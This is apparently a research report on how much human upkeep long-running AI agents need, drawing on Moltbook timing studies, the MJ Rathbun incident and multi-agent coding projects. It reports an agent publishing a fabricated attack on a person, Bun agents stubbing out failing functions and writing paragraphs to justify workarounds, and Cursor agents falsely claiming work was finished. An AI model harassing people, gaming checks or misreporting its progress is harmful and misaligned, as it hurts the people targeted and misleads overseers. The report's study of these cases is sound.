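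The free-speech line makes this hard to believe in full, because it continues "Always support the USA 1st ammendment", and language models rarely misspell "amendment". Shambaugh thinks this line and "Your a scientific programming God!" sound human, while many other lines read like AI. The file also instructs the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file, so an operator who was reading the agent's messages should have heard about the edits.

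Writing these lines was set-up if the operator did it before starting the agent, and redesign if they did it later. The lines took no human work only if the agent wrote them, and even then a person had chosen software that lets an agent rewrite its own instructions.

### How likely is it that the agent acted alone?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator ordering or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. But the introduction to the same post states as fact that the agent acted autonomously.

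The 5% figure seems about right or even a little high. The agent researched Shambaugh and produced one long post after another, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts contained obviously invented facts and read like AI-written text. The operator's own post, by contrast, rambled, had spelling mistakes, and used a different kind of apostrophe.

But most of this evidence shows only that a model wrote the words, which would also be true if the operator had sent a one-line request for an attack. To rule that out, Shambaugh has to rely on weaker points. The operator had little reason to expect the post to become famous, the agent didn't attack anyone else, and it left the post online after apologising, which suggests nobody was paying attention. An operator who enjoyed the attack might also have left it up. Someone also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story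 took off, though Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably responsible.

His split between 75% and 20% therefore depends heavily on whether one believes the operator, who had good reasons to play down their part. Ayrey's admissions made his bot look less independent, whereas this operator's account makes the agent look more independent and its owner less to blame. Shambaugh says the exact answer matters little to victims, because such attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace either way. The answer still matters a great deal for judging what agents can do without people.

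### Who would have repaired it?

The operator's quoted account doesn't mention any crashes or restarts. There may have been none in the 59 hours, a short time for software on a rented server, or someone may have fixed a fault quickly enough to leave no visible gap.

*What OpenClaw Does at 3am* (ArgoBox, 2026), another OpenClaw user's log, describes several failures. A bot for the messaging app Telegram kept restarting until a health monitor limited the restarts. After that it looked "stable" but was completely broken, and its owner noticed only when trying to use it. On another occasion, thirteen scheduled jobs started at once after a restart and used up the allowances of five model providers in ten seconds. The owner had 55 monitors on the wider system, but none was set to send alerts, and one machine was down for five days before anyone knew.

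MJ Rathbun also depended on scheduled jobs and several providers, so it could have had similar trouble. An agent that has used up its allowance with every provider has no model to work out a repair, so it has to wait until the limits reset or a person steps in. MJ Rathbun's operator might have noticed the blog going quiet, but nothing public shows how long that would have taken or whether they would have tried to fix the problem.

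It may be too late to find out who was operating the agent. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Unless the operator kept a copy, any record on them of the operator's messages, restarts and changes to the personality file is gone. The companies whose models the agent used may still have some of the prompts, but each would have only part of them because the operator kept switching between companies.

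## Can an outsider tell whether an agent is running unattended?

An outsider usually can't tell. Public timestamps can show that software is doing the posting, as they did for MJ Rathbun, but they rarely show whether a person restarted the software or told it what to write. Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to use timestamps to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Li classified the accounts by how evenly they spaced their posts.

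### Who could post on Moltbook?

Moltbook works much like Reddit, with accounts that post, comment and vote in topic-based communities. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw. When an operator installs Moltbook's instructions, the agent adds the forum to its heartbeat. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

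Within days, accounts on the site were debating whether they were conscious, announcing a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, and declaring humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly, and some readers took them as evidence that the agents had come up with these ideas by themselves.

Wiz, a cloud security company, examined Moltbook on 31 January and found within minutes that anyone could read and change its entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 each. A simple program could have registered millions more. A person could also publish as an "agent" by sending the site an ordinary web request, because Moltbook had no way of checking whether an AI had written the post.

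The database also held every agent's API key, the secret code that lets a program use an account, so anyone who found the database could post as any agent on the site. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* also reported this flaw. Gal Nagli of Wiz demonstrated it by changing an existing post. According to Fortune (2026), he said nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

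Wiz concluded that the network was largely "humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes who owned the accounts but gives little information about upkeep. Someone with 88 agents can't be typing all the agents' posts and may rarely look at them. Most of the 1.5 million accounts also did nothing visible. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded the site for 78 days and found posts from 175,886 accounts.

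A post on Moltbook could have come from an agent following its timer, an agent whose operator had just told it what to write about, a person typing, a script with no language model, or an intruder using someone else's key. Researchers have handled this uncertainty differently. Gautam and colleagues describe the site as populated exclusively by autonomous agents, which is hard to reconcile with what Wiz found. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the site doesn't restrict human participation and warns against strong claims about emergent behaviour. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) mentions one account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. That rate suggests automation, but the paper acknowledges that it didn't check whether all the accounts were non-human.

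### Li's test

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measures how evenly each account spaces its posts. Li reasons that an agent that acts only when its timer, or heartbeat, wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, whereas a person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li calculates the coefficient of variation (CoV) of each account's gaps, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Perfectly even gaps give a CoV of 0. Because the CoV is a ratio, it is comparable between an agent that posts every hour and one that posts every day.

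Li classifies an agent as autonomous if its CoV is below 0.5, human-influenced if it is above 1.0, and ambiguous if it is in between. The calculation excludes comments, because agents often comment in reaction to others, and gaps under one second, because they may come from duplicate submissions.

The second version of the paper, dated 12 February 2026, covers 226,938 posts from 55,932 accounts over 14 days. Li required at least five posts to classify an account, which excluded 46,094 accounts, more than four-fifths of the total. Of the remaining 9,838, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

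The table applies the test to three invented agents. The calculations are this report's own and use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of gaps.

| Agent | Gaps between posts (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a four-hour timer | 4, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 | 4.03 | 0.15 | 0.04 | Autonomous |
| Has the same timer, but its operator asks for one extra post | 4, 0.5, 3.7, 3.8, 4.1 | 3.22 | 1.37 | 0.42 | Autonomous |
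| Nobody touches it, but the forum closes for 44 hours | 4, 4, 44, 4, 4 | 12 | 16 | 1.33 | Human-influenced |

The operator's extra post splits a gap of 4.2 hours into gaps of 0.5 and 3.7. This raises the CoV about tenfold, but not enough to change the label. For the agent caught by the closure, four gaps are 8 hours shorter than the 12-hour mean and one is 32 hours longer. The squared differences average 256, so the standard deviation is 16 hours and the CoV is 16/12, or 1.33. The test therefore fails to detect the operator's intervention, and it gives a false positive for the second agent, where nobody stepped in.

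An agent also looks irregular if it sometimes chooses not to post. Li explains that an agent decides at each heartbeat whether it has anything to post. Suppose it wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability *q* each time, independently. Over a long run, its CoV approaches √(1 − *q*). An agent that posts on half its wake-ups would score about 0.71, which counts as ambiguous. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to count as autonomous, so the test can miss autonomous agents that often have nothing to post.

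Missing data has the same effect, since an uncollected post looks like one the agent never made. Ning Li describes the collection as complete, but *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) uses a dataset from another researcher, Xirui Li, that has more posts (290,251) despite ending two days earlier. If Ning Li's collection randomly missed 22% of the posts, roughly the difference between the two totals, even a perfect timer would score about 0.47. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that its crawler captured nearly every post in the launch weeks but only about 85% from June onward.

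### Irregular machines

Lewis accepts that regular posting around the clock can prove automation but argues that irregular posting doesn't prove a human was involved. An agent may act between heartbeats because another account mentioned it, or wait and retry because the site limits how often it can post. Its operator may also close the laptop it runs on or run out of tokens. In these last two cases, the operator causes the irregularity by failing to keep the agent running, not by telling it what to post.

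Large-scale data support this objection. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts still active near the end of their 40-day study and classed 99 as irregular, with CoVs well above 0.7. Yet these accounts typically acted every few minutes or faster. The busiest performed 58,995 actions a median of 0.012 seconds apart, too fast for a human to do by hand. These figures don't directly refute the test, because they combine posts and comments, and Li left out comments partly to avoid this kind of distortion. But they show that software can have a high CoV without anyone prompting each post.

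Very short gaps between comments are better evidence of automation. Lewis studied an account called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19% of them within a second of the previous one. Two of its comments, of 528 and 667 characters, arrived about four milliseconds apart. Lewis thinks this rules out a human puppeteer. But as with MJ Rathbun, the timing doesn't rule out an operator who told the agent what to write about.

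Another of Lewis's examples, an agent called Dominus, posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. The next day, it told another agent that it and its operator updated its memory files together when the operator saw it repeating a mistake. If this was true, Dominus was getting regular upkeep from a human even though it posted faster than anyone could by hand.

An automated account may also be little more than a script. Li found four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, nearly a third of all comments collected in the first ten days. Almost all appeared on 5 February. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script. The comments were more varied than usual, which could mean that several people were involved or that the script used many prompts.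 Either way, somebody seems to have set up the accounts to flood the site.

Moltbook has tried making accounts prove that they are AIs. Lewis reports that Moltbook suspended eudaemon_0 for failing one of these checks and later reinstated the account, but doesn't say whether a person had to intervene. Passing such a check would be weak evidence that nobody is involved, because a person can paste the question into a chatbot.

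### The shutdown

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-prompted to check the test against. An account's CoV was not significantly associated with the kind of content it posted or with its owner's profile. Li therefore relied mainly on a natural experiment. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, according to the paper, reset every agent's login and reopened on 3 February. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li took this as confirmation that human-influenced agents had returned first.

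But a closure makes the agents that return from it look irregular, as the invented example shows, and more data doesn't easily fix this. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, apart from one 44-hour gap, would have a CoV of 1.02 and count as human-influenced. So an account that was active before the closure and returned promptly would probably be labelled irregular no matter who was running it. Li could have avoided this by removing the gap before calculating the scores, but doesn't mention doing so in the methods section.

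The 36.9% is also puzzling because elsewhere in the paper, 54.8% of classifiable accounts have a CoV above 1.0. The lower figure may be left over from an earlier version. Compared with 54.8%, the early returners would still be unusually irregular, but by a smaller margin.

The dates are also inconsistent. In the methods section, the site goes offline at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and returns at about 13:25 on 3 February, almost 68 hours later. The introduction gives 1 February as the start of the outage, which would fit 44 hours. But other records include posts from 2 February, when the site should have been offline according to both sections. Lewis quotes one, and the archive of Gautam and colleagues appears to contain posts for every day it covers. *MoltNet* (2026) lists several datasets with material from that day. Li's paper itself reports 101 comments on 2 February from the four accounts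 that later flooded the site.

According to Wiz's timeline, Moltbook's team made the final repair at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted them. The timeline doesn't mention a closure, but VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that the site went offline temporarily. Perhaps it closed more briefly than Li thought, or only some functions stopped working. A full 44-hour closure would have distorted the scores it was supposed to validate, and if the site stayed partly open, Li had no clean before and after to compare.

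Li also gives conflicting explanations of how the regular agents came back. Li writes in the introduction that their operators had to notice the outage and log them in again. But in the results section, Li attributes the rise in the share of regular accounts, from 9.2% just before the restart to 47.9% just after it, to heartbeat-driven agents that "required no manual reconfiguration" and started posting before human operators re-engaged. That explanation also conflicts with the claim that human-influenced agents returned first. Li warns that errors may remain, because the study took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

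The introduction's version is better supported. Li's methods section describes a reset of all agents' login tokens, and VKTR also reports that Moltbook reset every agent's key. An agent with an invalid key still wakes up on its timer, but it can't post.

The login reset is still evidence of upkeep, even though the claim about who returned first is not supported. If the reset affected every agent, any account that posted both before and after it had probably received human help at least once, however regular its posts were. An agent with access to a browser and the right email account might have obtained a new key without help, though neither Li nor VKTR mentions this happening. The reset doesn't show how much work people did, since an owner with 88 agents may have reconnected them all with one script or logged each one in by hand.

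### Where the viral themes came from

Li also searched for the earliest post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous and checked the timing of the account behind it.

| Theme | Timing of the first account found | Fall in share of content after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Human-seeded |
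| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Ambiguous (CoV 0.881) | 7.22-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" stories | Not classifiable | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, but chance could explain this. Only four of the first accounts could be classified, and only 15.3% of all classifiable accounts counted as autonomous. If four were picked at random, the chance that none was autonomous would be about 51% (0.847^4).

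The drops in popularity are also hard to interpret. Li argues that the themes faded because they depended on people who now had to log their agents in again. But regular agents probably needed the same help, and fashions on a new website fade anyway. The themes' shares also fell partly because the mix of posts changed after the restart, with casual social posts down by about 60% and technical posts up by a third.

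Li traces the consciousness theme to a post from 28 January about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and thinks the post is sophisticated enough to suggest that a human carefully composed it. But language models write this sort of essay easily. Li doesn't name the account, but it may well have been Dominus, since Lewis cites an early post by that agent called "Error Correction is Everywhere - Pattern Recognition Across Domains". If so, Li sees signs of a human in an account whose comments came from software, judging by their timing. The post could still have involved both, because Dominus's operator may have suggested the topic and left the agent to write it.

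The explanation for "my human" is more convincing because it doesn't depend on timing. Moltbook's instructions suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day, and many did. People wrote that suggestion, though nobody had to prompt each agent separately.

Investigators can also try to trace individual posts to their authors. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit, did this for several of the most viral screenshots. According to Li, Stewart found that some led to human marketing accounts and others showed posts that had never existed on the site. This is much stronger evidence that people were behind those screenshots than irregular posting, but it doesn't show whether people were behind the hundreds of thousands of posts that nobody investigated.

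### Why did the regular accounts disappear?

Li identified 629 accounts as autonomous in the first ten days of data. Of these, 474 (75.4%) did not post in the later window, which ran to 10 February. Li suggests that many were experiments their owners had abandoned.

That is plausible for a website that became fashionable overnight. But an agent also goes silent if its server crashes, its operator stops paying for the model or its key expires. An outsider can't tell these causes apart from the forum alone. An agent may also break and then be abandoned because its owner doesn't think it worth repairing.

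The difference matters for judging how long an agent can run alone. If a bored operator switched off a working agent, we don't learn how long it would have lasted. If the agent crashed and couldn't restart itself, we know that it needed help by then. Counting all 474 accounts as breakdowns would make agents look much too fragile, and assuming that all their owners lost interest would make agents look too robust.

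Some of the agents may not have disappeared. The later window lasted only about five days, so some could have returned after it ended. Others may have come back under new names, since Zerhoudi and colleagues note that an agent can register an account with a single request, although a person is then supposed to verify it. Li counts 37,130 accounts that first posted after the initial ten days, but can't tell which of them, if any, belonged to returning agents.

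Zerhoudi and colleagues found even more silence in a longer study, which covered 40 days. Of 53,809 accounts with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had stopped more than two days before the end. The largest group was last active around 1–2 February. They attribute this to a wave of new agents that didn't stay. But the login reset happened at about the same time, so some of these agents may have stopped because nobody reconnected them. If so, a single missed act of provisioning would have ended many runs, but only the operators could confirm this.

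### Repairs can make an agent look more autonomous

For one later experiment, outsiders know some of what people did to keep the agents running. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, scheduling each to wake every 20 minutes. When a session ran into server or rate limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes changing how often the agent woke, so that the agent would complete the planned number of sessions.

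A perfect 20-minute schedule would give 504 sessions in a week, but each agent got about 400. Without the restarts, there would have been fewer sessions and probably longer gaps. Someone reading the agents' posts would have seen the sessions that took place, but not that people were keeping them going.

This kind of upkeep can reverse the result of Li's test. Suppose an agent posts every four hours and its server crashes. If its operator notices quickly and restarts it, one post might come an hour late. The gaps would then be 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4 hours, for a CoV of about 0.10, and the test would label the agent autonomous. If no one intervened and the server took until the next day to restart itself, the gaps might be 4, 4, 44, 4 and 4 hours. The test would then label the agent human-influenced, even though it recovered without human help.

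People can also change what many agents do at once by editing instructions the agents share. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found six changes in 40 days. The daily number of posts halved after Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat checklist around 1 March. Agents that download the checklist pick up such changes without any action by their operators, so an outsider looking at one agent's timestamps might wrongly conclude that its operator had stepped in.

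## How much help do agents need when they play games or write software for days?

Agents can now write software for hours, and by one company's account for a week, without anyone sending them a message. They still need people to decide what counts as correct work and to notice when many agents are stuck on the same problem. The upkeep is almost purely technical, since these projects don't require anyone to stock a fridge or sign a lease. People do much of it outside the chat, by rewriting tests, instructions and scaffolds as they watch the agents work.

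### Knowledge of the game in the tools

In 2025, two public projects, Claude Plays Pokémon and Gemini Plays Pokémon, had language models play through old Pokémon games. How well a model plays depends heavily on its scaffold. Binksmith notes that some developers gave their models tools for navigating the game world and reading the game's state, so that the models didn't have to rely on their poor vision. He expects models to do much better with such tools. The AI Village uses a general-purpose scaffold partly because, with a game-specific one, it's hard to tell how much of the problem the programmer has solved rather than the model.

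Suppose an agent playing a game has to get through a cave. With a plain scaffold, it sees a screenshot, has to work out which dark patches are walls, and presses one button at a time. A programmer who knows the game could instead give it a grid with the walls and exits marked, and a tool that takes a destination and works out the button presses. An agent that uses this tool chooses where to go, but the programmer's code finds the route. Nobody has to step in during the run, and the log won't show any help.

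It also matters when a programmer adds a tool. A programmer who adds the maze tool only after watching the agent wander around the cave for a day is rescuing the agent by redesigning it.

The developer of Gemini Plays Pokémon changed the scaffold during the first run that finished the game, and kept it fixed in a later run. The later run is much better evidence of what the agent could do unattended. But its scaffold still contained whatever the developer had learned from the first run, so that run is weak evidence of how the model would do in a game nobody had watched it play.

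### A C compiler in two weeks

In software projects, programmers pass much of their knowledge to the agents through tests. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler for the programming language C. (A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run.) Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor.

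Restarting the agents took almost no human work. A programming agent normally does part of a long job, then stops and waits for its user. Carlini replaced the user with a loop, written in a few lines of code, that starts a new session whenever the last one ends. One agent accidentally shut down its own loop with a command that closes every running shell. Carlini doesn't say whether he restarted it.

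The agents also divided up most of the work themselves. Each one claimed a task by writing a text file, and usually picked whatever seemed the most obvious next step. There was no lead agent, though Carlini gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good test suites, watched for mistakes the agents made, and wrote new tests to catch them. Claude had no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Near the end of the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on each change.

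The agents got stuck when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, each agent could work on a separate problem. But the kernel was one giant task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow down the cause. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

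This redesign was very important, but it didn't require a message to any agent. Carlini describes the agents as working "without active human intervention", which fits their individual sessions better than the two weeks as a whole. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) makes this qualification in its title.

Some problems remained even with Carlini's help. The compiler couldn't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, so it used GCC for that stage. Its code also ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such limitations but didn't fully succeed. These look like limits of the model, since he was there to help. He had given earlier Claude models the same project, and Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test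 suites but couldn't compile any large real program. He doesn't say how much his scaffold changed between attempts.

The most informative outside check came from Regehr (2026), whose research group wrote Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that test compilers with random programs. A report on GitHub had already found that Claude's compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr ran YARPGen in a loop, cut each failing program down to a few lines, and had Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, use it to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests run overnight and about 200,000 Csmith tests found no more mistranslations.

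There were no failures in 200,000 tests, so the true failure rate on such programs is probably below 0.0015% (3/200,000, a rule of thumb for 95% confidence). It had been about 5% in the GitHub report. Regehr gave Codex only the short failing programs and two good compilers to compare with, so these bugs had remained mostly because no one had run the right test. He still had to choose the tests, shrink the programs and, once, throw away a bad fix.

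Opinions of the finished compiler vary. Regehr was impressed in some ways but wrote that it isn't even a useful prototype to people who work on production compilers. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, known for the LLVM and Clang compilers, was generally impressed. In *CCC vs GCC*, the tester had to write a script that sent some files to GCC because Claude's compiler couldn't process them.

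### A browser in a week

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, claims a longer stretch without help. In January 2026, Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on a web browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. Lin, the engineer behind the project, wrote in a second post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that the system "didn't require any intervention from us" once it had started.

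This is easier to believe because, according to Lin, people could stop the running system but had no way to send it new instructions (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*).

They had done plenty of steering beforehand. Lin began with a single model and repeatedly told it to "keep going", but it lost track of its work and kept declaring success. Next, people started several agents by hand and nudged the ones that stopped. Then the agents coordinated through a shared file, but 20 of them got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to it. In a later version, a lead agent ran the project but sometimes went to sleep for no reason or claimed the work was finished. In the final design, planning agents split the browser into tasks, and workers carried them out and reported back.

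The team also rewrote the instructions as the project went on. Agents had been working on obscure features, writing code that locked up, and using outside libraries in a browser that was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin blames his instructions for the use of libraries, which they hadn't ruled out. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden ones.

So people corrected the agents between runs instead of during them. "No intervention" plausibly describes that one week, but it is a poor description of the whole project, which lasted about three weeks. Lin says agents made the "vast majority" of the changes in the week-long run, but doesn't say who made the rest. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor had found an AI system could mostly keep going for days without drifting from its task. That holds only for the later designs, since the earlier ones drifted badly.

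Two days after the announcement, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes tried to compile the browser and got 34 errors. They went back through 100 recent changes and couldn't find a version that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, 2026).

Lin later explained that the team had allowed small errors on purpose. When every change had to be perfect, one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it. He thought an agent would need to do a final clean-up before any release. By 22 January, he could show Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and without JavaScript, which the agents had switched off. Neither Lin nor Willison explains who or what got the code from its earlier state to this one.

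A system needs fewer interventions if its output doesn't have to work during the run, just as Mona's café needed fewer once Andon Labs tolerated an empty display case. Cursor had good reason not to require a working browser throughout, since it was studying how agents coordinate and never meant people to use the browser. But a week without help under those conditions is weaker evidence that agents can work unaided than a week in which the software had to keep working.

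The code would also be hard for people to take over. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees.

Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the same critic, embedding-shapes, then built a browser with much more human involvement, spending three days directing a single Codex agent. The agent wrote 20,000 lines of code that can display web pages, about an eightieth of the 1.6 million lines Willison gives for Cursor's browser. The two projects had different aims, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but one person's close attention may have saved a lot of computing.

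Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also found that a browser project needed human direction. In *Introducing Kitesurf*, the company's engineers recall that their AI-built prototype didn't work very well until they gave the agent a solid plan and a clear definition of success. They then relied on a large existing set of web browser tests.

### Eleven days of supervision

Bun, a program for running JavaScript, already had tests when its creator, Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes his part in unusual detail. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5 model, so he isn't a neutral judge of the result.

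The original codebase had 535,496 lines. Over 11 days in May 2026, Jarred Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once, at a cost of around $165,000. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections.

Bun's existing test suite contained more than a million checks and was written in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked equally well on the old program and the new one. Carlini had to build much of this kind of feedback as he went.

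Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He had them try three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, agents started disrupting each other's unfinished work with commands that set aside or discard changes, so he had Claude add a workflow rule against those commands.

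Later, Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile. They replaced functions that had errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem went away within a few hours.

The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Sumner had forgotten to raise a disk speed setting, so a single slow search could freeze everyone's work for minutes. This kind of upkeep has nothing to do with the model, and a human team on the same machine would have needed it too.

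For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and prompted Claude to change the workflows when he saw something wrong. He preferred this to fixing the code by hand. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists one step as letting the agents run and waiting about two days, which suggests less work for him than his own account does.

Sumner published the number of changes the agents saved each hour. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. on 6 May they saved 884. The longest gap was on the evening of 9 May, when they saved none for four hours in a row. These figures show that software was working through the night, as MJ Rathbun's activity on GitHub did, but not whether Sumner was awake or had to do anything to end the gap.

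He also decided when the work was finished. Once all the tests passed, he checked that they were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the new code. It still had 19 known regressions (things that had worked before), all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list, but Rust leaves that whole line out of release versions.

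Some outside evidence suggests that the new version works. Willison searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests that Anthropic is running the translated Bun on its users' machines. Sumner also quotes an engineer at the database company Prisma, who said the new version handled failures that had caused problems for the old one. Neither Willison nor the engineer was looking for bugs the way Regehr was.

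| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and feedback | Carlini collected existing tests and wrote more during the project | Web standards, reference images and the Rust compiler | Bun's own test suite, from before the project |
| Restarting agents | A script | People at first, software later | Workflows kept the agents going, and nobody says who dealt with the crashes |
| Changing the plan | Agents chose tasks, and Carlini changed the tests and roles | Agents planned during a run, and Cursor's team changed the design and instructions between runs | Sumner changed the workflows throughout |
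| Judging the result | Carlini | Lin and his team | Sumner |
| Outside check | 11 bugs, which another agent fixed | No clean build in 100 changes, and later a working demonstration | Rust files in a shipped product |
| Source | Carlini, Regehr | Lin, Willison, embedding-shapes | Sumner, Willison |

Bun is the only one of the three products that people seem to rely on, though its agents would probably rank as the least autonomous, and Cursor's as the most, if we counted only the messages people sent during a run. Sumner had a newer model and an easier task, since translating a program is simpler than designing one. His close supervision probably helped too.

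### What 40 prompts did

None of the three engineers published a count of their prompts. Yad Konrad did, for a smaller project in May 2026 in which a lead agent sent worker agents through a series of programming problems. In *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, Konrad counted 192 entries marked "user" in the lead agent's log, almost five times the 40 he had typed. Of the rest, 142 were reports from the workers, which the software had filed under the same label, and ten were mostly commands and automatic output.

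Konrad sorted the 40 by hand:

- 8 changed the direction of the work
- about 10 asked for a status report
- about 5 reviewed or approved something
- about 17 were small clarifications, acknowledgements and follow-up

The categories are slightly inconsistent. One prompt appears under two of them. Of the eight prompts that changed direction, the first set the goal, so it was a kickoff message and not an intervention. The last is an angry message he redacted, and it seems to be one of the entries he had left out of the 40.

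Konrad's best example of a useful prompt concerns branches, which are separate lines of work within a shared project. The agents were publishing a new branch for every problem and would have ended up with 72. Konrad told the lead agent, in capital letters, that this was wrong. It began reorganising the work within seven minutes, and the new practice lasted for the remaining ten rounds. Forty minutes after the complaint, he told the lead to stop relying on him, and it completed eight rounds without further prompts.

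Konrad thinks agents settle into a way of working that looks fine to them, and that an occasional outside remark gets them out of it. The problem with the branches fits this explanation well, because the agents that audited the work checked the quality of the code but not how it was organised. But the lead agent solved a similar problem on its own when it noticed that some workers had finished their tasks without reporting and asked them for their summaries.

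It is also unclear how much the correction helped. Konrad is probably right that the lead would have kept making branches, but 72 untidy branches wouldn't have stopped it from finishing the problems. He was improving work that would have continued anyway, not restarting an agent that had stopped.

The lead took an average of about 26 turns per prompt (1,026/40), but the prompts were unevenly spaced, with long stretches that had none and others that had several in an hour. The 41-hour session included two overnight idle gaps of about ten hours, so it doesn't show that the agents could work through the night. These figures come from one person's account of one session.

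### OpenAI's longer tasks

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks its researchers gave to agents in the preceding six months involved at least one intervention.

The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need for the task. The agent may have taken much less or much more time, so the figure doesn't show how long agents ran before somebody stepped in.

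OpenAI doesn't define "intervention". It says agents still need "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks, so its count of interventions presumably includes messages that corrected or redirected them. It might also include approvals, passwords or answers to an agent's questions. An AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

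The figure also covers only successes. Suppose agents attempted 100 such tasks and completed 60, 33 of them with an intervention and 27 without. If the interventions never did any harm, the agents alone would have completed between 27 tasks, if every intervention was essential, and 60, if none was. OpenAI's researchers could easily step in whenever they liked, so some of the interventions may only have saved time on tasks the agents would have completed anyway.

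OpenAI's researchers can't have been watching every agent closely, however. By mid-August 2026, their organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. The researchers had also begun to give agents longer and more complex tasks, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

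## How can upkeep be counted?

The simplest way to count upkeep is to divide the number of interventions by the hours an agent ran. This rate is easy to misread, so an experimenter should also report how much time people spent on upkeep, the longest period without an intervention, and how many of the interventions the agent needed. None of the deployments described so far has all four figures.

### Four measures

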